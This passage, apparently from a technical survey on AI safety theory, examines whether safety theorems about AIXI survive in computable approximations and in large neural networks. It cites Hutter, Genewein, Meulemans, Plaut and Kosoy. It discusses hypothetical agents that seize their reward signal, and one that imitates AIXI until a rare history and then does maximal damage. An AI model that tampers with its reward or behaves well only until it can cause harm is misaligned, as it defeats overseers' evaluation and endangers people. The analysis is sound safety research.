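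### What computable versions keep

AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI that can run on a finite computer because it considers only programs within set limits on length and computation time per step. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any of these programs that has a short enough proof that it never overstates its expected reward. With a length limit of 1,000 bits, however, each step of AIXI-tl takes about $10^{301}$ times as long as the time limit for a single program.

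A safety theorem that depends on the weights of environments does not apply to AIXI-tl, which picks one program to follow at each step instead of averaging over environments. The proof requirement doesn't make the programs harmless, because a program that would seize the reward signal passes if there is a proof of how much reward this will bring.

The 2010 approximation of AIXI is far more practical. It replaces the list of all computable environments with models that predict the next bit from at most the last $D$ bits, and computes their weighted average exactly. To plan, it samples possible futures at random instead of searching all of them (Monte Carlo search). It keeps Bayesian updating and a preference for simple models. Given enough data and samples, it can learn to act almost optimally in worlds that fit its models and let it recover from mistakes.

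But if each step takes 8 bits and $D$ is 96, its models use only the last 12 steps. In general they can't represent a world that behaves normally until the agent has mixed two chemicals eight times, because they can't include mixings from before those 12 steps in the count. Some of the main proofs about universal agents depend on the agent having models of such worlds. Without those models, we can't prove in the same way that an explorer must try everything, or that a pessimist will leave every new kind of catastrophe to its mentor.

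A better approximation might include these worlds and still lose the guarantee. In an earlier example, the environment $\mu_E$, which punishes the agent for causing a catastrophe, had $2^{-50}$ times the weight of the true one, or about $10^{-15}$. An exact Bayesian keeps this ratio until the catastrophe happens. A program that rounds weights below $10^{-12}$ to zero would predict almost equally well, but it would drop $\mu_E$, and the agent would lose its reason for caution.

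Theorems about AIXI's behaviour in the limit may also fail to carry over to agents that approximate it. Suppose an approximation's error after $t$ steps on a computer of size $n$ is $t/(n+t)$. A large enough computer makes the error as small as one likes at any given step, but on any fixed computer the error grows towards 1 as the agent keeps running, so the theorem wouldn't describe this agent on any real machine.

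The guarantees without this problem concern algorithms that a computer can run as stated. These algorithms include the filter that blocks every action not on a list, and Plaut and colleagues' agent, which asks for help in unfamiliar states. Kosoy's agent is also one when its states and hypotheses are few enough for exact calculation.

### Do large neural networks approximate the universal prior?

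Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI as the endpoint of Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, which increasingly powerful systems can approach but never reach. Because the measure is an average, a specialised system can still beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks. They also stress that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so one should compare it with a neural network's architecture and training method, or give it the same data that a trained network has seen before comparing the two.

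Genewein and colleagues suggest that today's methods may be moving toward AIXI. A large network that learns to predict text also learns to compress it, since a good predictor can encode its data in fewer bits. Training on very varied data could therefore approximate universal prediction within the limits of the hardware, and adding search and planning would supply the rest of AIXI. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They note that current models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning, and that people may build superintelligence before anyone has connected the theory with practice.

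Meulemans and colleagues draw a similar parallel, since many such models predict both actions and observations. But the models learn through small adjustments on batches of separate examples, not by exact Bayesian updating on one continuous history. Whether training can make them approximate a Bayesian with a universal prior is an open problem. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lose the grain of truth, and they don't know whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

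The parallel is a reasonable guide to what networks might become able to do, but a poor basis for applying safety theorems to them. Training rewards accurate predictions. If a catastrophe never occurs in the data, a network that gives it a probability of $10^{-15}$ instead of zero raises its loss by about $10^{-15}$ nats per prediction. That difference is too small to detect in any practical training run, yet the proofs for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs depend on probabilities at least that small.

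Scoring close to AIXI on Legg and Hutter's scale is no better evidence of safety. An agent could copy AIXI until it has seen a history to which the universal prior gives a probability of $2^{-1000}$, and then do as much damage as it can. Its score would still be within $2^{-1000}$ of the maximum, because the measure gives so little weight to what happens after that history. A few seconds of noisy video can contain more than 1,000 unpredictable bits, so a robot with a camera would reach such a history almost immediately.
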